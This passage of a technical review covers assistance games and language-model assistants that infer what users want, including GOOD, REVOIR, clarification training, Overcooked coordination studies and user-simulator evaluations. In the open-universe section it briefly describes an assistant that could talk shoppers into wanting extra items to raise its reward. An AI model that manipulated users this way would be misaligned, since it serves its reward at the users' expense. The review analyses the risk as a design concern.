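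The labels are the hardest requirement to meet, because the goal head learns from episodes in which someone knows the true θ. Such labels are easy to get when θ is a blueprint, but nobody has a collection of people's true preferences about, say, how to run a household. The researchers suggest using test cases as goals for programming and written task descriptions as goals for chatbots.

### Work since 2025

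The most direct successors came from Gensyn, a company that builds networks for distributed machine learning. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a Minecraft assistant that uses AssistanceZero's setup but learns from its own user. After each finished building, the system trains an updated assistant on the recording. This could ease the labeling problem, since a finished building shows what the goal was. The training data also comes from the person who needs help instead of the five recorded players.

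Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* applies the idea to programming exercises. A fixed language model writes the code, and a small trainable model decides when and how to step in, using the lines that the user keeps or deletes as evidence. The exercise is given, so the main uncertainty is how the user likes to work. Neither announcement reports measurements, and Gensyn now lists both products as legacy projects that it no longer maintains.

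Research with explicit goals has mostly gone back to small goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game has two shapes. In a construction task from *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches a simulated person who wants to join two blocks of particular colours. The helper must form its own hypotheses about the goal at every step, and it loses time if it commits to a wrong one too early. *MindZero* tries to train this kind of inference without the annotations that AssistanceZero needed.

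*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. Over T rounds, the person sees a state hidden from the assistant, and the assistant sees only the person's actions. The algorithms guarantee about 63% (a fraction of 1 − 1/e) of the total reward that the best pair of policies in hindsight would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the person and the assistant share a string of random numbers.

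The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, which no player in the Minecraft study did. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, but that doesn't help when each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses has its own hidden state. An assistant would again have to rely on what houses have in common.

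## Beliefs written in words: GOOD, REVOIR and language-model assistants

Because a Minecraft house fits on a grid, AssistanceZero could store its belief as a probability for each type of block in each cell. Most of what people want from a language model can't be laid out this way. Someone who asks for help shopping for a cake may want it dairy-free, big enough for twelve, or like the one their grandmother used to make, and it is natural to write each possibility as a sentence.

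Writing goals in words makes a belief about them much harder to keep. A designer can't list Θ, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, and nobody can pick out in advance the ones that describe something a person might want. Sentences also overlap. "Wants a vegan cake" and "wants a cake without dairy" can both be true, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 1 the way the probabilities of different houses did. There is also no trusted prior. Laidlaw and colleagues drew theirs from 2,586 houses that people had built, but no such collection exists for people's wishes in general. Finally, the standard assistance game fixes θ at the start, but goals shift during a conversation. A shopper may settle on a lemon cake only after the assistant asks about flavours.

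### CLIPS: a short list of goals and a language model for the words

One early system kept a short list of goals and used a language model only to interpret speech. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* and called it CLIPS. The assistant watches a person act, hears an instruction, and updates its belief on both:

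P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | plan for that goal).

A planner supplies the probability of the actions, as in Bayesian IRL. A language model supplies the last factor, the probability that someone with that plan would say those words. Suppose a person wants one of two gems, each equally likely, and asks for the red key. If the language model gives this request a probability of 0.03 when the plan needs the red key and 0.001 when it doesn't, the assistant's probability that the person wants the gem behind the red door rises from 0.5 to 0.03 / 0.031, or about 0.97. The update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, so it works even though any particular sentence is improbable.

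CLIPS worked in small simulated worlds, such as grids with locked doors and keys. People could give it evidence in ordinary language, but the goals still came from the designer's list. The designer also had to supply exact rules for how every action changes the world, and the planner had to find a joint plan for each goal. This is feasible when the possible goals are a few gems to collect, but not when the goal is "make my code easier to maintain", which has no agreed formal definition and no planner.

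### Open-universe assistance games

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, changed the assistance game by adapting an earlier framework for planning in worlds with an unknown number of objects. They treated goals the way that framework treats objects. They replaced the single fixed θ in the hidden part of the state with a set of goals {g₁, g₂, …} that can grow, shrink and change at every step. The reward is the number of current goals that the world satisfies.

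In the paper's example, a shopper starts with one goal, "buy cake ingredients". After some questions, the set of goals contains "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12" and "don't buy dairy". Once an item is in the cart, the set no longer includes the goal of buying it.

When the reward depends on goals that can change, the assistant has an incentive to change them. If it suggests candles, napkins and paper plates and the shopper agrees, it gains three goals that are easy to satisfy. An assistant that solved this game perfectly might talk people into wanting more things. Ma and colleagues' method doesn't maximize the reward, so their experiments don't test for this.

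### GOOD: propose, compare and prune

The method is called GOOD, short for "goals from open-ended dialogue". It replaces each part of exact inference with calls to a language model. After a round of conversation, it proceeds as follows:

1. A language model proposes new sets of goals or refines the existing ones.
2. For a sample of 30% of the possible pairs, a language model judges which of the two sets is more likely, given the conversation.
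3. A clear winner gets 2 win points and the loser gets 2 loss points. If both sets seem likely, each gets 1 win point, and if both seem unlikely, each gets 1 loss point.
4. The points define a Beta distribution, which describes an unknown rate between 0 and 1. Its mean is (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2).
5. Sets with a mean of at least 0.85 and a variance of at most 0.02 go to another language model, which chooses the next action. GOOD discards sets that have lost too often.

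The action can be another question or a step in the world, such as adding butter to the cart. Three clear wins without a loss give a set a mean of 7/8 and a variance of 0.012, so the assistant may act on it. A set with one clear loss needs eight clear wins to reach a mean of 0.85.

The rate in step 4 is how often a language model prefers one set of goals to its rivals, which differs from the probability that the person holds those goals. Adding implausible rivals raises a set's win rate even though the person has said nothing new. More comparisons also shrink the variance, even if the model makes the same mistake in all of them. GOOD can only compare sets it has proposed, so if none of them is right, a wrong one may still win often enough for the assistant to act on it.

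In the first experiments, a language model played ten shoppers and four people with a household robot, each from a written profile. The baseline assistant chose its actions from the whole conversation without tracking goals. The table gives a language-model judge's scores, out of 100, for assistants running on GPT-4.1-mini. "Direct ranking" means asking the model for the most likely goals instead of computing the Beta distribution.

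| Assistant | Grocery score | Robot score | Minutes, grocery | Minutes, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 75.5 | 31.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| GOOD, pairwise comparisons | 80.4 | 66.4 | 5.6 | 13.9 |
| GOOD, direct ranking | 84.1 | 54.0 | 7.7 | 16.5 |

Human raters, who scored some of the same runs, also preferred GOOD. They gave its pairwise version 75 for groceries and 63 for the robot, and gave the baseline 65 and 44. With the robot, the baseline often got stuck, repeating questions and useless actions as the conversation grew longer.

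The 2026 revision expanded the robot tests to ten profiles and added a third domain, writing Python code. Some simulated users wanted a function written in a particular style, and others wanted fixes for five real bug reports. GOOD usually took more rounds than the baselines, which made it slower and more expensive. The extra rounds also gave it more computation and more chances to hear from the user, so the comparisons don't isolate the benefit of explicit goals. In the 2025 grocery tests, when the assistants ran on the reasoning model o4-mini, GOOD with direct ranking scored 78.3, the same as the baseline, and took almost twelve times as long.

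### REVOIR: what is a question worth?

GOOD acts once a set of goals passes a threshold, regardless of the stakes. The packing assistant used a better rule. It compared the value of information, meaning how much an answer would improve the decision that follows, with the penalty for interrupting. When its belief in a ski trip was 0.88, fetching the skis was worth 0.52 on average, and knowing the destination would have raised that to 1. The gain of 0.48 exceeded the penalty of 0.2, so the assistant asked.

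Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied this rule to goals in natural language. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. When someone asks an ambiguous question, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five readings of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR scales the scores so that they add up to 1.
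2. It drafts an answer, and the model scores how well that answer would serve each reading. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
3. It proposes five clarifying questions and, for each, simulates the reply that a person with each reading would give. That makes 25 simulated replies.
4. After each simulated reply, it rescores the readings, drafts a new answer and values that answer. The average, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
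5. If the best question is worth more than answering now, REVOIR asks it. Otherwise it answers.

Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The model gives the 1947 film a score of 6, the 1994 remake 3 and a 1973 television version 1, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Naming the 1947 actor is worth 1 if that is the right film and 0 otherwise, or 0.6 on average. Asking "Which version?" first ensures a correct answer, worth 1. If the penalty for the extra exchange is 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, which is more than 0.6, so REVOIR asks.

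The decision changes if the person can correct a wrong answer. Naming the 1947 actor still succeeds 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the person corrects the assistant, with a penalty of 0.1, and then gets the right answer. Answering at once is now worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, more than the 0.9 for asking, because most people would not have to write a second message. If a wrong answer also did damage worth 0.3, answering first would be worth 0.96 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.84, and the assistant should ask. In the question-answering experiments, however, penalties depended only on the number of words, so REVOIR's calculations never included harm from a wrong answer.

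Valuing questions by their consequences also keeps an assistant from asking them only to reduce its uncertainty. An assistant with that aim might ask whether the person saw the film as a child, since the reply would help it decide between 1947 and 1994. It might also ask questions that would change its belief without changing its answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that maximizes information in this way. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, it asked up to nine questions per conversation and never scored above 0.54 for correctness, while REVOIR reached 0.55 with 5.6 questions. Answering immediately scored 0.49, and a model that rephrased the reference answer scored 0.62.

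When simulated users could correct mistakes, REVOIR relied on their corrections and asked fewer questions, as the example suggests. With the largest allowance of words, it went from 5.6 questions per conversation to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections. With the smallest, it went from 1.9 questions to 1.0, but users also made 1.25 corrections, so they stepped in slightly more often overall.

Answering several readings of an ambiguous question can work as well as asking what the person meant. When allowed to reason, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to list every actor who had played Santa, and these direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, though the scoring didn't penalize length. Covering several readings works for film trivia, but not for a task like baking a cake, where an assistant can't make several versions and let the person choose.

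### The household test

The larger result comes from ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which an assistant prepares breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All methods used Llama-3.1-70B, and the table shows results for people who were not in the training examples.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
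|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct (reasons before each step) | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO (fine-tuned to ask) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples beat the fine-tuned assistant by 13 points, using about a fifth as many questions. For people who did appear among the examples, REVOIR scored 58.8% and the fine-tuned assistant scored 44.1%. This comparison is less informative because the examples in REVOIR's prompt were those people's true preference profiles, so it only had to work out which one applied.

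The middle rows show how much the form of the belief matters. In the "whole profiles" version, REVOIR had only six hypotheses, each a complete description of a person. It did no better than ReAct, although both REVOIR versions used the same rule for asking questions. The other version gave each preference its own probability, so the probabilities of "likes butter" and "drinks coffee" could rise or fall separately. With 16 yes-or-no preferences, this belief covers 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. AssistanceZero's cell-by-cell belief used the same simplification, and neither belief can represent that some preferences tend to go together.

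The researchers set the penalty for each question at only 0.0005 in this test. REVOIR still stopped after two questions because it estimated that a third would add almost nothing, even though an assistant given the preferences scored almost ten points higher. Some of that gap comes from possibilities that REVOIR's language model did not generate. Some may also come from how the method calculates the value of a question.

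### What the weights mean

In the Santa example, a score of 6 became a weight of 0.6. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also describe the scores as a kind of log-likelihood. Under that reading, scores of 6, 3 and 1 would become e⁶, e³ and e¹, which normalize to weights of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. Answering at once would then be worth 0.95 and asking 0.9, so REVOIR would answer. The language model's scores are the same in both cases, and nothing in its training determines which conversion is correct.

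The model also scores readings only by how well they fit the conversation, so a common reading and a rare one that fit equally well get the same weight, whereas a Bayesian prior would favor the common one. Evidence also has a limited effect when REVOIR rescores a whole conversation, because a reading that scores 1 keeps a tenth of the weight of one that scores 10, however much evidence has counted against it. In the packing example, by contrast, every item multiplied the odds by 7.4. One variant of REVOIR on ADAPT adds up scores from turn to turn, which is closer to Bayes' rule.

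REVOIR doesn't use a language model's token probabilities, even though they look like a more principled source of uncertainty estimates, because the probability of a sentence also depends on typos and length. CLIPS did use a language model to estimate likelihoods. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives practical reasons to ask the model to state its uncertainty instead, even though models that do so tend to be overconfident. Most commercial models don't reveal token probabilities. Sampling many answers at every step and measuring how much they disagree is too slow and expensive for a long task, and training a separate confidence estimator takes labelled examples.

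Matsnev had models state two numbers, one for confidence in the next action and one for how much the request left unsaid. A single confidence figure can be low because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and only vagueness calls for a question. On household tasks, half of them deliberately vague, using two numbers instead of one improved a combined measure of asking when needed and not otherwise by 73%. The assistant still asked whenever the second number passed a fixed threshold, regardless of the stakes.

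Bajgar and colleagues checked the calibration of QVIRL's intervals, but no one has done the same for REVOIR's weights by counting how often readings with a weight of 0.6 turn out to be right. The results show that the weights are useful for deciding when to ask, but not whether they are accurate enough to justify acting without permission.

### Looking one question ahead

REVOIR values each question as if the assistant would act straight after the reply. The assistant can ask several questions in a row, but only if each one looks worthwhile by itself. Suppose a plain breakfast is worth 0.6 to anyone, and each of four special breakfasts is worth 1 to a different kind of person and 0 to everyone else. Two yes-or-no questions would identify the kind of person. Each question subtracts 0.1, so asking both is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. After only one reply, two equally likely kinds remain, so a special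 breakfast is worth 0.5 on average and the plain one is still better. The first question therefore appears to lose 0.1 for no gain, and the assistant serves the plain breakfast without asking anything.

Looking two questions ahead would solve this example but take much more computation. With five questions and five readings, one step takes 25 simulated replies. Each of these could lead to 25 more at the next step, making 625 at that step, and every one requires new scores and a new draft. The same growth in conditional plans limited the cooking game to a few turns, and here a language model also has to run at every branch.

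Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report total tokens but no per-turn figures. On Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens, depending on how many words it was allowed, while ReAct used 2,600. Running ReAct 20 times, taking a majority vote on whether to ask and then picking the best result used 73,900 tokens and scored 0.564, slightly above REVOIR's best of 0.553. For a chatbot, a fourfold to eightfold increase in computing may be acceptable if it prevents a serious mistake, but it is harder to justify for every routine message.

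### Models that keep no explicit belief

Ordinary language models already ask questions sometimes, so an explicit belief is worth adding only if it improves on them. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models find out what a user wants. They took fully specified tasks from shopping, professional work and computing, and had a language model rewrite each one as a vague request. For example, a request for a particular toy excavator became "I need something to keep him busy". A simulated user knew the full task and revealed more as the conversation went on. When the assistant decided to start work, the researchers checked whether it ranked the true task first among 15 candidates. Random guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time.

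They tested 14 models:

- five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 9 to 397 billion parameters
- GPT-5.4 and its mini and nano versions
- Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- Claude Sonnet 4.6
- GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5

On average, the 14 models identified the task 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computing. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best single result, 61% in computing. Several of these developers have since released newer models, and the researchers ran all 14 with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. But more reasoning might not have helped. In REVOIR's tests, GPT-5.4-mini asked fewer questions when it reasoned more, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer.

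How long each model talked before starting work hardly varied with the task. GPT-5.4 started after one or two turns in all three settings, while the smallest Qwen model talked for six to nine turns and still did poorly. Models that could do a task also often failed to discover its goal. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the shopping tasks when they knew the goal, but their success at discovering it ranged from 8% to 54%.

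Fifty people who took the assistant's place identified the right product 48% of the time. This result isn't directly comparable with the 22 to 32%, because the people worked on only five shopping products and began with more concrete requests. Under the same conditions, the median model got about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, got 37%. The standard errors are 7 points for the people and 6 for GLM-5.1, so the people's lead over GLM-5.1 could be due to chance, but their lead over the median model is much clearer.

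In a follow-up experiment, Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of the conversations that people had led and asked them to pick the product. The median rose from 25% to 49.5%, which suggests that people had the advantage in asking good questions, and that the models could draw the right conclusion once those questions had been asked. A method for choosing questions might have helped the models, but a better posterior over the same conversation would not have fixed their failure to ask.

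The researchers collected the rankings in a separate conversation so that the list of candidates wouldn't give the task away. They also collected confidence scores for some models. In shopping, the smallest Qwen model was confident and wrong 53% of the time, with confidence measured relative to the other runs. Researchers can therefore extract something like a belief from a model that never uses it to decide when to stop asking questions.

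### Training a model to ask

Training can also improve a model's questions without having it maintain a belief about what the user meant. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) state in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that their assistant, CIGAsk, responds to the conversation without keeping explicit probabilities over the possible meanings. During training, a simulated user who knows the intended meaning answers the assistant's questions. The assistant earns reward for the accuracy of its final answer and for each useful question. To measure usefulness, a second model with fixed weights computes how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1, which counts towards the reward with a weight of 0.3.

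A further reward term adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when it asks about a clear one or fails to ask about an ambiguous one. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model had learned from example conversations but never asked for clarification, and it scored 0.58 on questions about financial tables. Afterwards it scored 0.80, and it asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Since only 16% of requests in that collection are ambiguous, about three in five of its questions would still be about clear requests.

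Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask a question when another assistant's action failed. They rewarded it for raising the average log-probability of the words in the user's true goal. Across five assistants, the model raised the success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. In an ablation, they instead rewarded questions that a language-model judge rated as good. Success on unfamiliar airline tasks then fell from 14.3% to 8.0%, whereas the information-based reward raised it to 17.3%.

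In both methods, something like a Bayesian update happens only during training, when the true goal or answer is available. The trained model then has to recognize from experience when a question is likely to help, as AssistanceZero did with its search switched off. This avoids the repeated simulations that REVOIR runs, but a designer can't tell the model that mistakes have become more serious, or inspect which goals it considered. Transfer is another weakness. STaR-GATE, an earlier method that trains on conversations that ended well, satisfied 34% of preferences on ADAPT, no more than the untrained model.

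### An assistance game for post-training

Laidlaw and colleagues outlined how developers could turn the post-training of language models into an assistance game. Each training conversation would have a hidden goal, such as a program's test cases. A simulated user would know the goal, and the assistant would have to discover it while helping. The two would share a reward for the result. Unlike a rating for a single reply, this reward would credit the assistant for asking questions that led to better work later in the conversation.

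Several groups have carried out parts of this. CIGAsk uses a hidden intent, a simulated user and a reward for the final answer, but it allows at most three questions before a short reply and needs each request labelled as ambiguous or not. Dai and colleagues came closer by training the smallest Qwen model with reinforcement learning on hidden shopping goals, with a reward for ranking the true product highly and a small penalty for each turn. The model identified the product 24% of the time, up from 15%, and the share of cases in which it was confident and wrong fell from 53% to 19%. However, it only had to identify the task and never carried it out.

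AssistanceZero trained an assistant to predict the goal, plan with that prediction and help build a house. Neither GOOD nor REVOIR trains an assistant to do the same over a long conversation. Shopping and factual questions also have correct answers that a program or another model can check. A person who wants help with a difficult letter may recognize a good one when they read it, but no hidden text specifies its contents in advance.

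## Testing with people and with simulated users

Researchers can score QVIRL on recorded demonstrations because its assistant only watches. Once an assistant acts, a recording no longer works as a test. Suppose a recording shows a shopper whose assistant asked how many guests were coming, and a newer assistant asks about allergies at the same point. The recording doesn't show how the shopper would have answered, because the shopper was responding to the question about guests. If an assistant can choose from five questions at each of three turns, there are 125 possible sequences, and each recording covers one.

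In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that determines which state follows each action. A recording shows only how the user responded to the actions an earlier assistant took, so testing each new version requires a volunteer or a user simulator, now usually a language model, to play the user again.

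### What a live study costs

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a customer-service assistant with about 40 people in each of nine groups, except one group for which they could find only 22. Each person held four conversations, which took 35 to 40 minutes in total. Testing one version of one assistant therefore took about 340 people, 1,370 conversations and 210 hours.

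Comparing two assistants takes more conversations. If one succeeds in 60% of conversations and the other in 70%, a study needs about 350 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the success rates are 60% and 65%, the study needs almost 1,500 with each.

Letting every participant try every assistant reduces these numbers, because differences between people then largely cancel out. But people get better with practice, so researchers have to add warm-up rounds and vary the order. In *CooT* (2025), a study of a cooking game, participants played an unscored warm-up and then seven games with seven different agents in each kitchen.

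Suh and colleagues used a quicker design with 283 people. After a practice turn, each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better one each time. This produced at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants. But the conversation always continued from the preferred reply, so each assistant often had to build on the other's reply instead of its own. That makes the design less suitable for testing an assistant whose early questions are meant to help later in the conversation.

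Training needs far more interaction than any of these studies provide. AssistanceZero trained on the equivalent of about 5,500 full-length episodes, while its human study had 16 episodes.

### Overcooked

Because so many episodes are needed, researchers may want to train an agent with copies of itself. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this approach in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. Both know what earns points, so the agent has to coordinate but doesn't have to infer a hidden goal.

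Self-play had worked well in competitive games such as Go, where an agent that expects a perfect opponent does even better if the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, expecting a perfect partner can lower the score. In one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses a branch worth 8 if its partner responds correctly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

The researchers compared three kinds of agent. One trained with itself, and another trained with a small population of other agents. The third trained mostly with a human model, a network that imitated recorded players. For each of five kitchens, they had 12 to 17 recorded games between two people. They used half to build the human model and the other half to build a separate simulated person for testing.

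The agents that had never trained with a human model scored very well when paired with agents like themselves and much worse with the simulated person. One self-play agent used only the top pot, so it waited there while its partner filled the bottom one.

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online. Each person played with one kind of agent in all five kitchens, so there were at most 300 games in total. Population training alone had used 12,500 to 27,500 games (5 to 11 million steps) per agent in each kitchen. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it outscored the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01).

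These figures leave out 41 games. Some were cut short or had an inactive player, and in many others the person was getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With these games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Excluding them makes sense in a study of cooking, but a deployed assistant will also have users who test its limits.

The advantage was also smaller with people than in simulation. The researchers suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated person couldn't do.

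Later work changed both the task and the training. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) introduced people with their own preferences, such as a cook who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup. An agent trained with a varied pool of partners spoiled that cook's plan, because all those partners had learned to make onion soup. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that the 2019 agents, including the one trained with a human model, still get stuck in the simplest kitchen if a person leaves plates on several counters.

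Carroll and colleagues suggested that training across many kitchens might recover most of what self-play loses. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) supports this. Its agent, trained with varied AI partners in varied kitchens, scored higher with real people than every alternative tested, though only in two kitchens. Agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 new ones.

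### One model in every role

The same language model can now supply the assistant's predictions about the user, simulate the user during training and testing, and judge the result. Errors in the model can then go unnoticed because every part of the test shares them.

In the packing example, asking was worth 0.8 because the person always gave a clear answer. Suppose that only 40% of people do, and the rest say something like "whatever you think". With a belief of 0.88 in a ski trip, asking is then worth

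0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.52 − 0.2 = 0.51,

slightly less than the 0.52 for fetching the skis at once. An assistant whose human model always answers clearly will ask anyway. If the same model plays the user in the test, every question gets a clear answer and asking looks like the right policy. This is a particular concern for REVOIR, which uses a language model to imagine replies and has not been tested with real users.

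Suh and colleagues measured how misleading such a test can be. They trained a small assistant with one language model playing the user and two others judging the conversations. In tests with the same simulator and judges, the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when people compared its replies on writing tasks with those of the untrained assistant, they preferred the trained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance.

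The researchers also fine-tuned a simulator on real users' messages and used it to train a second assistant. People preferred this assistant to the untrained one 58.1% of the time and to the first trained one 57.3% of the time. The two trained assistants scored nearly the same with the role-playing simulator, 88.5 and 88.7, so those scores didn't reflect people's preference. With the fine-tuned simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5.

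Testing with a simulator not used in training is therefore a useful check, if it differs enough from the training partner. The two trained assistants scored about 5 points apart with each of two other role-playing simulators, one that opened with real users' messages and one with assigned personalities. They scored almost 10 points apart with a second fine-tuned simulator, which neither had trained with. Training with a larger role-playing model didn't significantly improve the assistant, but training with a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

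### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

The most direct comparison of simulated users with people is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026). It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant handles requests from airline and shop customers by looking up and changing records. The study kept the assistant (GPT-5.2) and the 165 tasks fixed and changed only the customer. Three separate groups of people, 451 in all, played the customer, and so did 31 language models.

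The models were more cooperative and more uniform than people. The table compares people with GPT-4o, which many earlier studies used as a simulator.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

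In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave a name and postcode only when asked, in a three-word fragment, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences, specified a refund method and finished in three turns.

The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching as much as 77.8%. It was lower with four models fine-tuned to imitate people, but the researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions. The researchers also combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

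Simulators also rated the assistant too generously. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the assistant seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18%. But it was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the task had succeeded.

τ-bench's own automatic check, which compares the final records with the expected ones, matched people's judgements poorly as well. People considered 70.6% of the conversations it failed to be successes. Some of these may be errors that customers didn't notice, so neither measure can simply replace the other.

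Asking a simulator to behave more like a person didn't fix the problem. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human baseline has weaknesses too. Participants acted out assigned requests, and all lived in the United States. GPT-5 also screened their conversations and discarded those it classified as careless. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that one researcher had accepted. If it tended to discard conversations from people who behaved unusually, the remaining participants would resemble simulators more closely than real customers do.

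Newer general-purpose models don't seem to be closing the gap. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% with three recent models as customers, against 63.6% with people. The human figure is the same as in the March study, but the paper names GPT-5.5 as the assistant, while the March study named GPT-5.2. If the human figure was reused, some of the difference between simulated customers and people may come from a better assistant. Simulators trained for the purpose came within 10.3 points of the human figure.

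### Which people a simulator resembles

In January 2026, Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using τ-bench's shopping tasks and GPT-4o as the assistant. Changing only the model that simulated the user moved GPT-4o's success rate from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For the human study, they sorted 18 tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the assistant succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They then measured the gap between simulated and human success rates at each level and averaged the gaps to get a calibration error. The table shows this error for people aged 18 to 34.

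| Group | Calibration error | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was, and it grew with age. Among people over 55, the assistant succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

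Part of the calibration error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task that the assistant completes 20% of the time will fail in all five runs about a third of the time, and will then count as having a 0% success rate. People will do better than that on it. This can't easily explain why the error differs between groups, since their tasks all came from the same pool.

Adjusting the simulator for one group can make it worse for another. Limiting its politeness moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different level of difficulty. The fit improved for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but worsened for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English.

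Testing with simulators can also mislead developers about what to fix. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. Most of the failures with people began with something the customer did, such as misunderstanding the task or following only part of it.

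### Simulators as a first filter

Zhou, Sun and colleagues still recommend simulators for fast, repeatable comparisons. They advise developers to compare many assistants in simulation, have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking holds. This is sensible if the simulator inflates every assistant's score equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But a simulated customer who volunteers every detail removes the advantage of an assistant that asks good questions, so the ranking can be biased against assistants that track their uncertainty.

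Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, had six simulators replay 351 real work sessions and rank nine assistants, then compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The highest rank correlation was 0.67, which means that simulator ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs of assistants correctly. The simulator with the best overall score for realism and ranking had a correlation of 0.44, or about 26 pairs. The same language model classified both the real and the simulated reactions, so shared errors may have raised the agreement.

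The researchers also tested the measures used to evaluate simulated users. They planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing a different goal, dropping requirements or approving broken work. Three existing sets of measures each caught five or six of the ten. Two graduate students had checked one of these sets, *VISTA* (2026), by rating messages from 150 conversations in each setting. When averaged into one score, the existing measures even favoured the simulated users that approved broken work.

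Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten faults with their measures, but they had designed both the faults and the measures, and they counted a drop in any one measure as a detection. When only half of the simulated users approved broken work, their measures of group behaviour detected this no better than chance.

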